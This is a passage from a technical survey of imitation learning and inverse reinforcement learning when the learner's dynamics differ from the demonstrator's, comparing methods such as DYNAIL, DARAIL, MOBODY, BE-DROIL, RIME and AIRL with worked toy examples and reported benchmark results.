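Φ(s,a,s') = log P_source(s'|s,a) − log P_target(s'|s,a),

where the average runs over practice in the target, r_θ is a reward from adversarial imitation, and η sets the strength of the correction. Φ has the opposite sign to DARC's Δr only because the learner now practises in the target. In both methods, a transition costs more the likelier it is where the learner practises and the less likely it is in the other environment.

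The reward in practice is

log [D/(1 − D)] + η {log [q(s,a,s')/(1 − q(s,a,s'))] − log [q(s,a)/(1 − q(s,a))]}.

D is a discriminator over state-action pairs, and the two q's are DARC's classifiers with the labels reversed. All three output a high value for the demonstrator's data. D and q(s,a) are trained to separate the same two sets of pairs, so if both were perfect they would be equal. At η = 1 they would then cancel, leaving only the classifier that takes (s,a,s') as input. DYNAIL is then close to GAIL with the next state as an additional input.

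DYNAIL therefore still rewards copying actions, as GAIL does. When the learner with a gain of 0.6 takes the action 0.83 to reach 0.5, the discriminator penalises it, and Φ adds a second penalty because the same action would have taken the demonstrator to 0.83. State matching handles this case better.

The error bound compares the learned policy π̂ with the learner's best policy π*, but in the demonstrator's environment:

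KL[ρ_π̂ ‖ ρ_D] ≤ KL[ρ_π* ‖ ρ_D] + O(γ√ε*/(1 − γ)).

Here ρ_D is the demonstrator's state-action distribution, and ρ_π̂ and ρ_π* are the distributions that π̂ and π* would have in the source. The number ε* measures how much the two dynamics disagree along the path of π* in the target. The bound's main attraction is that disagreement elsewhere doesn't loosen it. But it limits how far the policy would stray from the demonstrator in the source, where the policy will never run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and say that extending the result to the target would require a known reward.

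The experiments used 40 demonstrations per task. In the first set, the demonstrator was a standard Ant and the learners were Ants with one or two crippled legs. Behavioural cloning, GAIfO, AIRL and three other methods all did well on the unaltered body and got worse as more legs were crippled. DYNAIL also performed best on a Half-Cheetah, an arm and a humanoid, each with a broken joint, and on a four-legged robot on a slippery floor. The comparison did not include SAIL and I2L, the closest alternatives among state-matching methods.

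On Half-Cheetah with a wall behind it, DYNAIL beat an agent trained on the true reward. That agent tended to run backwards, which is easier to learn, and got stuck at the wall. DYNAIL's learner ran forwards because the demonstrator had.

The designer has to choose η without seeing the reward. Liu and colleagues train learners with several values of η and keep the value whose learner produces (s,a,s') data that are hardest to tell from the demonstrator's. On the Ant with one crippled leg, this measure correlated with the return.

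### DARAIL: carrying the source behaviour into the target

DARC makes the learner's runs in the source resemble good runs in the target. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, point out that this doesn't make the same policy good in the target, where its actions may have different effects. This is the same problem as copying a demonstrator's actions, except that the demonstrations are the learner's own runs in the source.

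The problem is worst when the source robot is the broken one. In DARC's original tests, the target robot had the broken joint, and the policy learned to send that joint commands near zero, which have the same effect on both robots. When the source robot has the broken joint, the policy can learn any command for it, and the intact target robot then carries that command out. An exact Δr would discourage this, because a non-zero command affects the two robots differently, but the estimated correction was evidently too weak.

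Their method, DARAIL, uses "source" and "target" as DARC does. It needs the reward in the source but not in the target.

1. DARC trains a policy in the source, and its runs there become state-only demonstrations.
2. A new policy practises in the source, with one step in the target for every hundred. Each source transition gets the weight w = P_target(s'|s,a)/P_source(s'|s,a), which is exp(Δr), so that the data stand in for practice in the target.
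3. A GAIfO discriminator D(s,s') learns to tell the weighted transitions from the demonstrations.
4. The new policy trains on the reward w·r + (1 − w)(−log D), and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Where the two dynamics agree, w is 1 and the policy receives only the task reward. For the transition with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, w is 0.25, so three quarters of the weight goes to resembling the demonstrations.

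The table gives average returns. In the first four rows, a joint is frozen in the source, 80 percent of the time for Ant and Walker and always for the other two. In the remaining rows, gravity in the target is 1.5 times normal.

| Mismatch | Body | DARC in source | DARC in target | DARAIL in target | Trained in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen joint | Half-Cheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
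| | Ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| | Walker | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
| | Reacher | −11.2 | −26.3 | −13.7 | −7.2 |
| High gravity | Half-Cheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| | Ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
| | Walker | 4,130 | 257 | 4,409 | 4,254 |
| | Reacher | −17.2 | −55.3 | −9.5 | −8.3 |

DARAIL recovered most or all of the performance DARC lost when transferred to the target domain. It also outperformed GARAT in all eight cases, scoring 5,357 to GARAT's 3,380 on the Ant with the frozen joint. This case is hard for GARAT because no action can make a frozen joint move.

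Imitation alone doesn't explain these gains. A version without the task reward scored 3,239 on the same Ant and only 525 on the high-gravity Walker. DARAIL also depends on DARC's demonstrations. When gravity in the target was half normal, DARC earned only 348 on Ant in the source. DARAIL reached 990 in the target, less than the 2,058 that DARC's own policy scored there.

Guo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

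J(π*) − J(ζ) ≤ B + C·[d + e + 2R₁ + 2W·R₂ + (6W + 1)K √(log(4/δ)/2m)],

where ζ is DARAIL's policy and B is DARC's shortfall in the source. In the brackets, d is the smallest achievable gap between the new policy's transitions and the demonstrated ones, e is the training error, and R₁ and R₂ measure how easily the discriminator overfits. W is the largest weight, K the largest discriminator output and m the number of demonstrated samples. C is larger when the reward is harder to express through discriminators.

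Unlike DARC's bound, this one doesn't require the best target policy to do well in the source. But it is loose. With W capped at 100, as in the experiments, and δ = 0.05, the last term falls to K only after about 790,000 samples. The proof also assumes that an ideal DARC policy can reproduce the target's best runs in the source, which a robot with a frozen joint may not be able to do.

### When the best behaviour lies where the dynamics disagree

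A penalty for disagreement applies whichever environment is more favourable to the learner. Suppose an action succeeds 10 percent of the time in the source and 90 percent in the target. The correction is log 9 = 2.2 for success and −2.2 for failure. Because the action usually fails in the source, the average correction there is −1.76, so the learner is penalised for trying an action that works very well in the target.

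This matters most when the learner can't practise at all and has only a large fixed data set from the source and a small one from the target. DARA, the version of DARC for this setting, lowers the recorded rewards where the dynamics disagree, while other methods discard those transitions. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that one classifier for the whole data set is hard to train on so little target data. They sort transitions into clusters by next state and train a classifier in each. Clusters where the dynamics differ less keep more of their source data, but every cluster keeps some, so the learner still sees every region. On Half-Cheetah under five times normal gravity, their method scored 71 and DARA scored 32, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100.

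Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MOBODY*, go further and learn the target's dynamics, so that the policy can train in a model of the target, even in regions where the dynamics gap is large. They have only 5,000 target transitions, against a million from the source, so a model trained on the target data alone is poor, and one trained on both mostly reflects the source's dynamics.

MOBODY exploits the fact that reaching the same next state takes different actions in the two environments. It gives each environment its own action encoder, ψ_source or ψ_target, and shares everything else:

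z = φ(s), s' = T(z + ψ(z,a)).

The encoder φ turns a state into a code, ψ turns an action into a change in that code, and T turns the result back into a state. On the line, φ and T could leave positions unchanged, with ψ_source = a and ψ_target = 0.6a. The model would learn from the source data that a new position is the old one plus a displacement, and would need the few target transitions only to learn the factor 0.6.

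Training penalises errors in the predicted next state. It also pulls z + ψ(z,a) towards the encoding of the true next state, and requires T to return the original state when ψ is zero. The policy then trains on imagined steps from the target model as well as on the recorded data. MOBODY still applies two penalties. It uses DARA's correction on the source data, and it penalises imagined steps for which the predictions of seven copies of the model differ. This second penalty depends on uncertainty about the target dynamics, regardless of the source dynamics.

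Guo and colleagues tested MOBODY on four bodies, with the target's gravity or friction set between a tenth and five times normal. Over the 32 cases, it averaged 45 on the same 0-to-100 scale, compared with 31 for the best rival. DARA averaged 28, the same as IQL, a standard algorithm that ignores the mismatch. The largest gains came with large mismatches, as expected from the argument against penalties. On Walker with five times the friction, MOBODY scored 27 and DARA scored 5. On Hopper with gravity or friction at five times normal, no method reached 10.

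The paper describes MOBODY's losses as slight, but some were large. SRPO scored 109 to MOBODY's 70 on Half-Cheetah at half friction, and 67 to 34 on Hopper at half gravity. Yet SRPO had the lowest average of any method, 20, so its assumption that good policies visit similar states seems to work very well in a few cases and fail in most.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the papers don't all modify the same body. MOBODY and *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) change the target body, whereas *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) changes the source body. DARAIL's results suggest that whether a penalty works can depend on which body is changed.

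### What the designer has to supply

Only DYNAIL can learn from demonstrations alone.

| Method | Source | Target | Reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARC | Where the learner practises | Where it will work | Needed | None |
| DYNAIL | Demonstrator's environment | Where the learner practises and works | Not needed | States and actions |
| DARAIL | Where the learner mostly practises | Where it will work | Needed in the source | Produces its own with DARC |
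| Xia and colleagues | Large fixed data set | Small fixed data set | Recorded in both | None |
| MOBODY | Large fixed data set | Small fixed data set | Recorded in both | None |

MOBODY needs rewards because of how it trains the policy. The part of its model that predicts states needs only states and actions. A designer with recordings of the demonstrator and some of the learner's own runs could fit the two encoders to them, then use the target model to label the feasible transitions with the learner's actions, as BCO does with an inverse model. Guo and colleagues didn't try this.

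## Imitating when the new dynamics are unknown during training

MOBODY needs some transitions from the target, but a designer may have none. For example, nobody can record how a robot moves with worn gears before the gears wear out. The designer can still prepare the learner for the worst dynamics it might meet, have it stop when its data no longer apply, or let it adapt after deployment.

### A learner with an unknown gain

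Suppose a learner on the line has a gain g between 0.5 and 1.5. It has to reach 1 in two steps without going past it, because there is a drop just beyond. The demonstrator, with a gain of 1, took the action 0.5 twice. The table shows where the learner ends up.

| Strategy | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the demonstrator's actions | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 (falls) |
| Follow the demonstrator's policy in every state | 0.63 | 1 | 1.13 (falls) |
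| Prepare for the worst case | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Stop at an unfamiliar position | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Measure g, then correct | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The second row assumes that the demonstrator would head straight for 1 on its last step, with the action 1 − s. In the third row, the learner commits to two equal actions that are safe for every possible g. Each action can be at most 1/3, so if g turns out to be 1, this caution leaves the learner short by a third of the distance.

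Stopping at unfamiliar positions does no harm when g is 1, but at any other gain the learner stops after one step. The last strategy starts with the safe action 1/3 and divides the distance moved by 1/3 to find g. When g is 1, the learner misses the demonstrated position 0.5 but still arrives on time. When g is 0.5, the cautious first step leaves the learner short of 1, which it would have reached with full power on both steps.

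### The worst case in an uncertainty set

Robust imitation starts from an uncertainty set, which contains all the dynamics the designer wants to prepare for. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, use

U = {P : TV[P(·|s,a), P_D(·|s,a)] ≤ κ for every s and a},

where P_D is the demonstrator's dynamics. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If a step succeeds 90 percent of the time for the demonstrator and κ is 0.1, U includes dynamics in which it succeeds only 80 percent of the time. The learner then solves a minimax problem:

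min over π, max over P in U: E_{s∼ρ_P}[L(π(·|s), π_D(·|s))].

Here π_D is the demonstrator's policy, ρ_P is the state distribution that π_D would have under dynamics P, and L measures how far the learner's action is from the demonstrator's. The learner aims to keep its loss small even under the dynamics that lead π_D to the states where the learner copies it worst.

For example, suppose the demonstrator takes the action 0.5 on flat ground, which makes up 90 percent of the recording, and 0.9 on slopes. The learner's network is too crude to tell the two apart, so it must output one action for both. Plain cloning with a squared loss picks the average, 0.54. If the opponent can move 20 percent of all visits from flat ground to slopes, slopes make up 30 percent of visits and the best choice is 0.62. Choosing 0.62 instead of 0.54 lowers the average loss under the changed dynamics from 0.040 to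 0.034 but raises it under the original dynamics from 0.014 to 0.021.

A network that copied both actions exactly would pay no such price, because its loss would be zero everywhere. But it would still take the demonstrator's actions whatever they led to, as in the second row of the table. The objective prepares a learner for unfamiliar states, not for actions whose effects have changed. At half gravity, Gangwani and Peng's Ant failed with the demonstrator's own policy, so a learner that solved this minimax problem perfectly would fail too. (Designers can apply the same worst-case reasoning to reward inference, a subject of the next section.)

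### Reweighting the recording with a balance equation

The designer can't sample from the unknown dynamics, so the opponent has to work with the recording. An older method, DRBC, lets it choose any state distribution close to the recorded one, including distributions that the demonstrator's policy could not produce under any dynamics. Agrawal and colleagues' method, BE-DROIL, rules these out with a balance equation:

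Σ_{s'} ρ(s,a,s') = π_D(a|s) [(1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s̃,ã} ρ(s̃,ã,s)],

where μ is the distribution of starting states. This is the condition that every valid distribution has to meet, as in the theory behind GAIL, with π_D choosing the actions. Because ρ includes the next state, the unknown P doesn't appear in the equation.

The opponent's best choice then reduces to a weight for each recorded transition:

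w(s,a,s') = max(0, h(e/τ)), with e = L(s) + γE[Q(s',a')] − Q(s,a).

Q enforces the balance equation, and τ limits how much the weighted data can differ from the recording. Because h is increasing and equals 1 at zero, a transition gets more weight if the learner copies it badly or if it leads to states that the learner copies badly. Each round of training updates Q and τ, then clones the demonstrator with the new weights. The learner doesn't need practice or a simulator.

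However, no set of weights can add a state that the recording lacks. On the line, the recording contains no entry for 0.25 or 0.75, where the learner would land with a gain of 0.5 or 1.5. Total variation also doesn't measure how far apart two outcomes are. Without noise, gains of 1 and 1.01 lead to different positions after any non-zero action, so the total variation distance between the outcomes is 1, the maximum. Agrawal and colleagues prove that dynamics in U can change the distribution of transitions by at most κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, as in their tests, this bound reaches 1 at κ = 0.01 and no longer excludes anything.

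BE-DROIL was tested on four simulated bodies with changes in gravity, joint stiffness, damping, friction or motor range. It kept higher returns than plain cloning and DRBC on Hopper, Ant and Walker. On Half-Cheetah, it did best when the back joint was stiffer, but its returns fell more steeply than DRBC's as damping and friction increased. BE-DROIL used settings tuned on Ant for every body, whereas DRBC had separate settings for each. Preliminary retuning closed most of the gap.

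### Robust task inference with a pretrained model

BE-DROIL trains a new policy for every task. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) instead applies the minimax step to a behaviour foundation model, a network that learns a family of policies from exploratory data before it is given a task. A vector z of 50 numbers selects one policy, π_z, from the family. The model learns two functions, F and B, such that F(s,a,z)·B(s') predicts how often π_z will visit s' after taking action a in state s. In each state, π_z takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

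Normally, the designer infers the task by searching for the z whose policy best copies the demonstration. The robust versions instead search for the z with the smallest worst-case loss and leave the pretrained networks unchanged. RBFM-Light lets the opponent shift a share ε of the visits onto the states with the highest loss, as in the example with slopes. RBFM-Heavy adds the balance equation.

The tests covered four tasks on each of three simulated bodies, with four demonstrations per task:

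- Walker had up to 35 percent more gravity, up to twice the body mass or up to 30 newton-metres of friction in each joint.
- A four-legged robot had gravity tilted by up to 37 degrees, softer ground or motor commands limited to as little as 30 percent of their range.
- Cheetah had motors up to 30 percent weaker, up to 25 newton-metres of joint friction or joints limited to as little as 60 percent of their range.

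In most cases, RBFM-Heavy had the highest returns, RBFM-Light came second, and their lead over ordinary task inference grew with the size of the change. On Cheetah with moderate friction, ordinary inference earned almost no return, while the RBFM-Heavy policy could still run. Every method collapsed under the tightest limits on motor commands. On Walker with added mass, both RBFM versions also beat BE-DROIL and DRBC. Inference took 5 minutes for RBFM-Light and 10 for RBFM-Heavy, compared with more than 5 hours for DRBC and 6 for BE-DROIL, although pretraining took another 14 hours.

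The comparison with BE-DROIL may favour the new methods, because a behaviour foundation model also generated the demonstrations. The methods also depend on good pretraining. With 100,000 exploratory transitions, no method was clearly better than another, and a consistent difference appeared only with a million.

In the same experiments, a small ε gave the four-legged robot higher returns on the jumping task under the original dynamics, but its returns dropped sharply on softer ground. A large ε, the more cautious setting, modestly lowered returns under the original dynamics and made the decline more gradual. Agrawal and colleagues chose ε = 0.8 from this comparison. A designer who doesn't know the new dynamics can't run the comparison and has to guess ε.

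### Practising at the extremes

Four years earlier, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, had prepared learners by sampling a few dynamics from the expected range. Their method, RIME, needs a demonstrator for each sample and lets the learner practise in all of them. For each practice environment i and demonstrator j, a discriminator D_ij gives a high output to the demonstrator's state-action pairs. The policy minimises

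Σᵢ E_{(s,a)∼ρᵢ}[maxⱼ log(1 − D_ij(s,a))],

where ρᵢ is the learner's distribution in environment i. The maximum picks, for each pair, the demonstrator that the learner resembles least.

Chae and colleagues trained policies with gravity at 50 and 150 percent of normal and tested them at 5 percent intervals in between. The table lists the mean return over that range, then the lowest return.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
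|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,130 / 649 | 971 / 313 | 1,300 / −18 | 2,334 / 1,989 |
| GAIL with pooled data | 1,798 / 959 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 3,689 / 2,998 | 3,614 / 2,857 |
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 4,577 / 4,261 | 4,269 / 3,712 | 4,402 / 3,910 |

Robustness need not reduce performance in the middle of the gravity range. On Ant at around normal gravity, RIME beat the best returns of GAIL policies specialised for either extreme. Adding normal gravity to a training set that had contained only the extremes raised RIME's mean return on Half-Cheetah from 4,269 to 5,013, but lowered it slightly on Ant.

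Both varied demonstrations and practice under varied dynamics mattered. When the learner had demonstrations from several environments but practised only in the normal one, it was more robust than ordinary GAIL, though it still did poorly.

On the line, demonstrators with gains of 0.5 and 1.5 would start with actions of 1 and 1/3. The learner can therefore learn from RIME's demonstrations how the right action depends on the dynamics, which it can't do with BE-DROIL. But a learner at 0 can't yet infer its own gain, so it has to compromise. A first action of 2/3, halfway between the two, would take it past 0.5 if g were 1. The designer also needs demonstrators and practice environments at both ends of the range, which is much more than a single recording.

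### Stopping when candidate policies disagree

Goel and colleagues, whose learner can stop partway through a task, make no assumption about how large the change in dynamics is. Their learner has recordings of states and actions from the original dynamics, and recordings of states alone from the new ones. The same demonstrator policy must have produced both sets. The method therefore suits cases where someone can film the demonstrator under the new dynamics but can't record its commands.

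The algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows when policies are deterministic:

1. Keep every candidate policy that agrees with all the labelled recordings, and choose one to run.
2. Use the unlabelled recordings to select a small set of the other candidates as validators. For any candidate that might be the demonstrator's policy, the validators should rarely raise their first objection later than that candidate would.
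3. Run the chosen policy until any validator would take a different action, then stop.

Let |Π| be the number of candidate policies, C the highest possible cost of an episode, and η the tolerated share of late stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring a small computational error,

- the chance of stopping during an episode under the original dynamics is at most Z/m;
- the regret under the new dynamics is at most C·(η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n),

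where Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉⌈2/η⌉ + 1) log|Π| + log(5/δ). Regret is the learner's extra cost compared with the demonstrator's, counted only up to the moment of stopping.

Neither bound depends directly on the length of the task, but both require a lot of data. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, Z is about 979. The learner needs about 19,600 labelled recordings to guarantee a stopping rate of 5 percent. With as many unlabelled ones, its regret could still be 35 percent of C.

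The learner may also stop far more often under the new dynamics. Its probability of stopping there is bounded by Z/m plus the total variation distance between the demonstrator's state trajectories in the two environments. If those trajectories never overlap, the learner may stop every time. In the line example, a learner that stops at 0.25 has no regret, because the penalty for failing to arrive comes after the stop.

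In experiments by Goel and colleagues, the demonstrator took over whenever the learner stopped. This closed 99.8 percent of the gap in return between plain cloning and the demonstrator with a pendulum 40 percent heavier than in training, 51 percent on a two-legged walker with motor torque cut to 40 percent, and 61 to 98 percent in harder modes of three Atari games. Under the original dynamics, the equivalent of g = 1, the learner stopped unnecessarily in 1.6 to 6.2 percent of episodes.

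The demonstrator supplied much of the recovered performance, so these figures measure the timing of the handover more than the learner's skill. Each demonstrator had also been trained with reinforcement learning in both environments. Handing over would not help if the demonstrator's policy failed under the new dynamics. The practical version approximated the theory and used only 30 labelled recordings, too few for the guarantee to be meaningful. It helped less when the change in dynamics did not lead to unfamiliar states, recovering only 11 to 14 percent of the performance gap with torque at 60 percent or with wind.

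### Detecting a shift and learning from it

When no one can take over from the learner, it has to improve by itself. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) combines preparation before deployment with learning afterwards. Its method, RAIL, starts with expert demonstrations and a large supplementary set from weaker or random policies. A discriminator d(s,a) estimates how expert-like each state-action pair is, and behavior cloning weights the pair by d/(1 − d).

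After deployment, RAIL watches for unfamiliar states by computing

κ(s) = [p_E(s) + p_S(s)]/2,

where p_E and p_S estimate how likely the state is to belong to the expert and supplementary data. If κ(s) stays below 0.4 for more than 20 steps, RAIL treats the learner's recent experience as more supplementary data. It then updates the discriminator and clones the learner's own actions with the new weights.

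The tests added random noise to the states of four simulated bodies. On a scale where an expert scores 100, plain cloning scored between 1 and 10 at the highest noise level, while RAIL scored between 39 and 62 even before any online learning. Without noise, the two scored within a point of each other, so RAIL's preparation sacrificed almost no performance. RAIL needed the breadth of the supplementary data. With only the best part of that data, it scored 3 instead of 39 on Ant at the highest noise level.

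Online learning improved the policies further, and more than continued training with GAIL did. Updating only after a detected shift gave better overall results than updating continuously and cut training time by about 54 percent.

However, noise in the states is not a change in dynamics, and Yoon and Seo present their work as addressing unfamiliar states. On the line, RAIL's detector could miss a gain of 0.5 if the supplementary data included the position 0.25. Even after detecting a shift, RAIL clones actions that the learner already takes, favouring those that resemble the demonstrator's. A learner with a gain of 0.5 needs the action 1 at position 0, but neither the demonstrator nor a policy that has settled on the action 0.5 would take it there.

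Measuring the gain would require a model of what the learner's actions do. Refitting BCO's inverse model after deployment would provide one, and a single step is enough on the line. A real robot would need more steps, and the designer would have to choose early actions that are safe under any dynamics the robot might have.

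## Corrected imitation compared with reward inference

A learner that measures its gain after deployment can correct its actions, but it still aims for the states in the recording. If it knew the demonstrator's reward, it could plan its own way to earn it under any dynamics it met. Suppose the reward on the line is 1 for each step spent at position 1. Every learner that can get to 1 will go there, including the one that moves in steps of 1/3 and can never stand at 0.5. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) motivate reward inference on the grounds that a reward describes a task more succinctly than a policy does and transfers better. They ask, for example, whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train a different car in another.

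Atkeson and Schaal had tried the idea on a real robot in *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997). A robot arm built like a human one had to swing up a pendulum after a demonstration. Copying the demonstrated motion did not work well enough, so the robot learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts, and a planner used both to compute a policy. With this method, the robot learned quickly. Reward inference needs the same division under dynamics mismatch, with the goal taken from the demonstrator and the dynamics from the learner's own practice.

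### Keeping the dynamics out of the reward

Potential shaping is one way for the demonstrator's dynamics to get into an inferred reward. For any function Φ that gives each state a number, adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s' leaves the best policy unchanged, because the agent later loses whatever it gains by entering a state. The shaped reward and the original therefore can't be told apart from a recording of the best policy.

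On the line, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at position 1 and zero elsewhere. Entering position 1 then adds 9 to the reward, each further step there subtracts 1, and leaving subtracts 10. After discounting, the penalties cancel the bonus exactly.

The cancellation fails if the designer stores this reward as a function of state and action. At 0.5, the action 0.5 earns the extra 9 because it would take the demonstrator to 1. The same action takes a learner with a gain of 0.6 only to 0.8, where no deduction offsets the 9. From 0.8, the action 0.2 earns another 9 and moves the learner to 0.92. The learner can continue this way, collecting 9 at every step without ever reaching 1.

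Fu, Luo and Levine designed AIRL to avoid this, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The version that I2L borrows has a single function f(s,a) in its discriminator. The version for transfer splits f into two networks:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g estimates the reward and h accounts for the shaping. In a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, the ideal g is the true reward plus a constant, and the ideal h is the optimal value function plus a constant. The value of a state depends on what the agent can do from there, and therefore on the dynamics, so the designer discards h after training and keeps only g.

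### The recovery theorem and its conditions

AIRL's main theorem gives conditions under which an inferred reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics. Both rewards must depend only on the state, the inferred reward must explain the demonstrator's behaviour, and the demonstrator's dynamics must satisfy a "decomposability condition". A companion theorem shows that any inferred reward with the right optimal policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

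The decomposability condition holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The proof compares the inferred reward r' with the true reward r. If both lead to the same optimal policy, then for some function f of the state,

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s).

Neither reward depends on the action, so the average of f over the next state can't depend on it either. In a deterministic world, f must therefore have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. The links extend this equality to all states, so f is constant and r' differs from r only by a constant.

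The condition fails on a chessboard if a piece has to move to an adjacent square of the other colour every turn, because no white square is then linked to a black one. With γ = 0.9, a false reward can add 9 to the true reward on each white square and subtract 10 on each black one. These changes have the same discounted total for everything the piece could do from a given square, so they do not affect its behaviour. But a learner that could also stand still could stay on a white square and collect the extra 9 every turn. Fu and colleagues note that a "stay" action in every state is enough to satisfy the condition, provided the agent can get from any state to any other.

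When the dynamics involve chance, the condition isn't enough, because the average of f can stay the same even if f differs between states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a two-state world where every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 otherwise. The two states are linked, but the choice of action doesn't affect the next state, so the demonstrator's behaviour fits a reward for being in state 1 as well as it fits a penalty for being there.

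### An altered maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal after the transition probabilities changed. When g also depended on the action, the new policy was only slightly better than random.

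In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The reward was learned when the way round a wall was on the left, and the point then had to reach the same goal with the way round on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other inferred rewards favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked. I2L could get stuck at the wall too.

In the third test, the reward came from a four-legged ant that ran forwards, and the learner was the same ant with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The table gives average returns over five runs.

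| Method | Return on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL policy moved over without retraining | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL (infers a reward from whole trajectories), state-only | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The AIRL learner earned 41 percent of the return possible with the true reward. Its return was close to the 141 that Ni and colleagues' f-IRL later earned on a similar body. The learner turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the best policy for the intact ant was to run sideways. Matching the intact ant's poses would have given a learner no incentive to turn.

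The AIRL learner trained on the disabled ant using its inferred reward, while the GAIL policy had no training there. AIRL's gain over GAIL is therefore evidence that it outperforms a copied policy, but not that it outperforms imitation methods that also train on the new body.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the dynamics stay the same. With 50 Half-Cheetah demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. On Ant, the score fell less, from 1,239 to 1,089. A state-only reward also can't represent preferences about the actions themselves, such as a preference for saving effort.

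### Why behaviour in one world can't guarantee transfer

Many tasks have rewards that depend on more than the current state, and this can cause problems. For example, suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. One candidate reward, R₁, gives 1 for A and 0.5 for B, while another, R₂, gives 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The action is worth 0.75 on average under both, so a demonstrator whose alternative is worth 0.7 takes the action under either reward.

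Under the learner's dynamics, the action leads to A 90 percent of the time, so it is now worth 0.95 under R₁ and 0.55 under R₂. The learner should take the action under R₁ and choose the alternative under R₂, but it cannot determine which reward is right from any amount of the demonstrator's data.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general when a reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Their result covers the three standard models of a demonstrator: it always takes a best action, it takes better actions with higher probability, or it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Under each model, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action leaves the behaviour unchanged as long as the action's average reward stays the same. If the new dynamics differ from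 the old ones at all, some reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly gives the wrong optimal policy under the new dynamics.

The example depends on the alternative worth 0.7. Skalse and Abate use the same rewards of 1 and 0.5 in a world where every other transition has zero reward, and there the two reward functions agree on the ranking of policies under any dynamics. Each policy's return is then the discounted number of times it takes the action, multiplied by a positive constant.

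To show how badly transfer can fail, they describe a slippery grid in which a move to the right goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for every step with a rightward part and −1 for every step with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for each diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Moving right earns an average of 1 under both. Once the grid stops being slippery, the learner moves right under the first reward function and left under the second.

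They also prove that even a tiny change in the dynamics allows the worst possible disagreement between rewards that fit the same behaviour. This can happen when rewards and penalties are large. If an action's two equally likely outcomes have rewards of 100 and −98.5, its average reward is 0.75, whichever outcome has the 100. When the odds shift to 51 to 49, the average becomes 2.74 if the more likely outcome has the 100 and −1.24 if it has the −98.5.

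AIRL's theorem is compatible with these results because it allows a much smaller set of rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) had already acknowledged that its negative results might not hold for a restricted set, since the restriction could remove every counterexample. But the designer then has to know that the true reward belongs to the restricted set, and can't confirm this from the recording.

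### Learning from demonstrators with different dynamics

A second demonstrator can remove much of the ambiguity. In the example with two outcomes, a demonstrator for whom A happens 90 percent of the time would take the action under R₁ and the alternative under R₂. The second demonstrator in the wall case, who could jump, helped for the same reason.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) gives a test for whether two demonstrators are enough to identify the reward. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain it, the test applies to demonstrators that share a reward r(s,a) and act somewhat randomly. One such demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state. Shaping depends on the next state, so a change to the reward that counts as shaping under one set of dynamics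 usually doesn't under another. Two demonstrators with different dynamics therefore determine the reward up to changes that count as shaping under both.

The test writes each demonstrator's dynamics as a matrix P with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each next state. The matrix E has the same shape, with a 1 where the row's state is the column's state and 0 elsewhere. The columns of E − γP span all the shaping changes. The two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if

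rank[E − γP₁, E − γP₂] = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. A rank of 2|S| is impossible because adding a constant to the reward counts as shaping under any dynamics.

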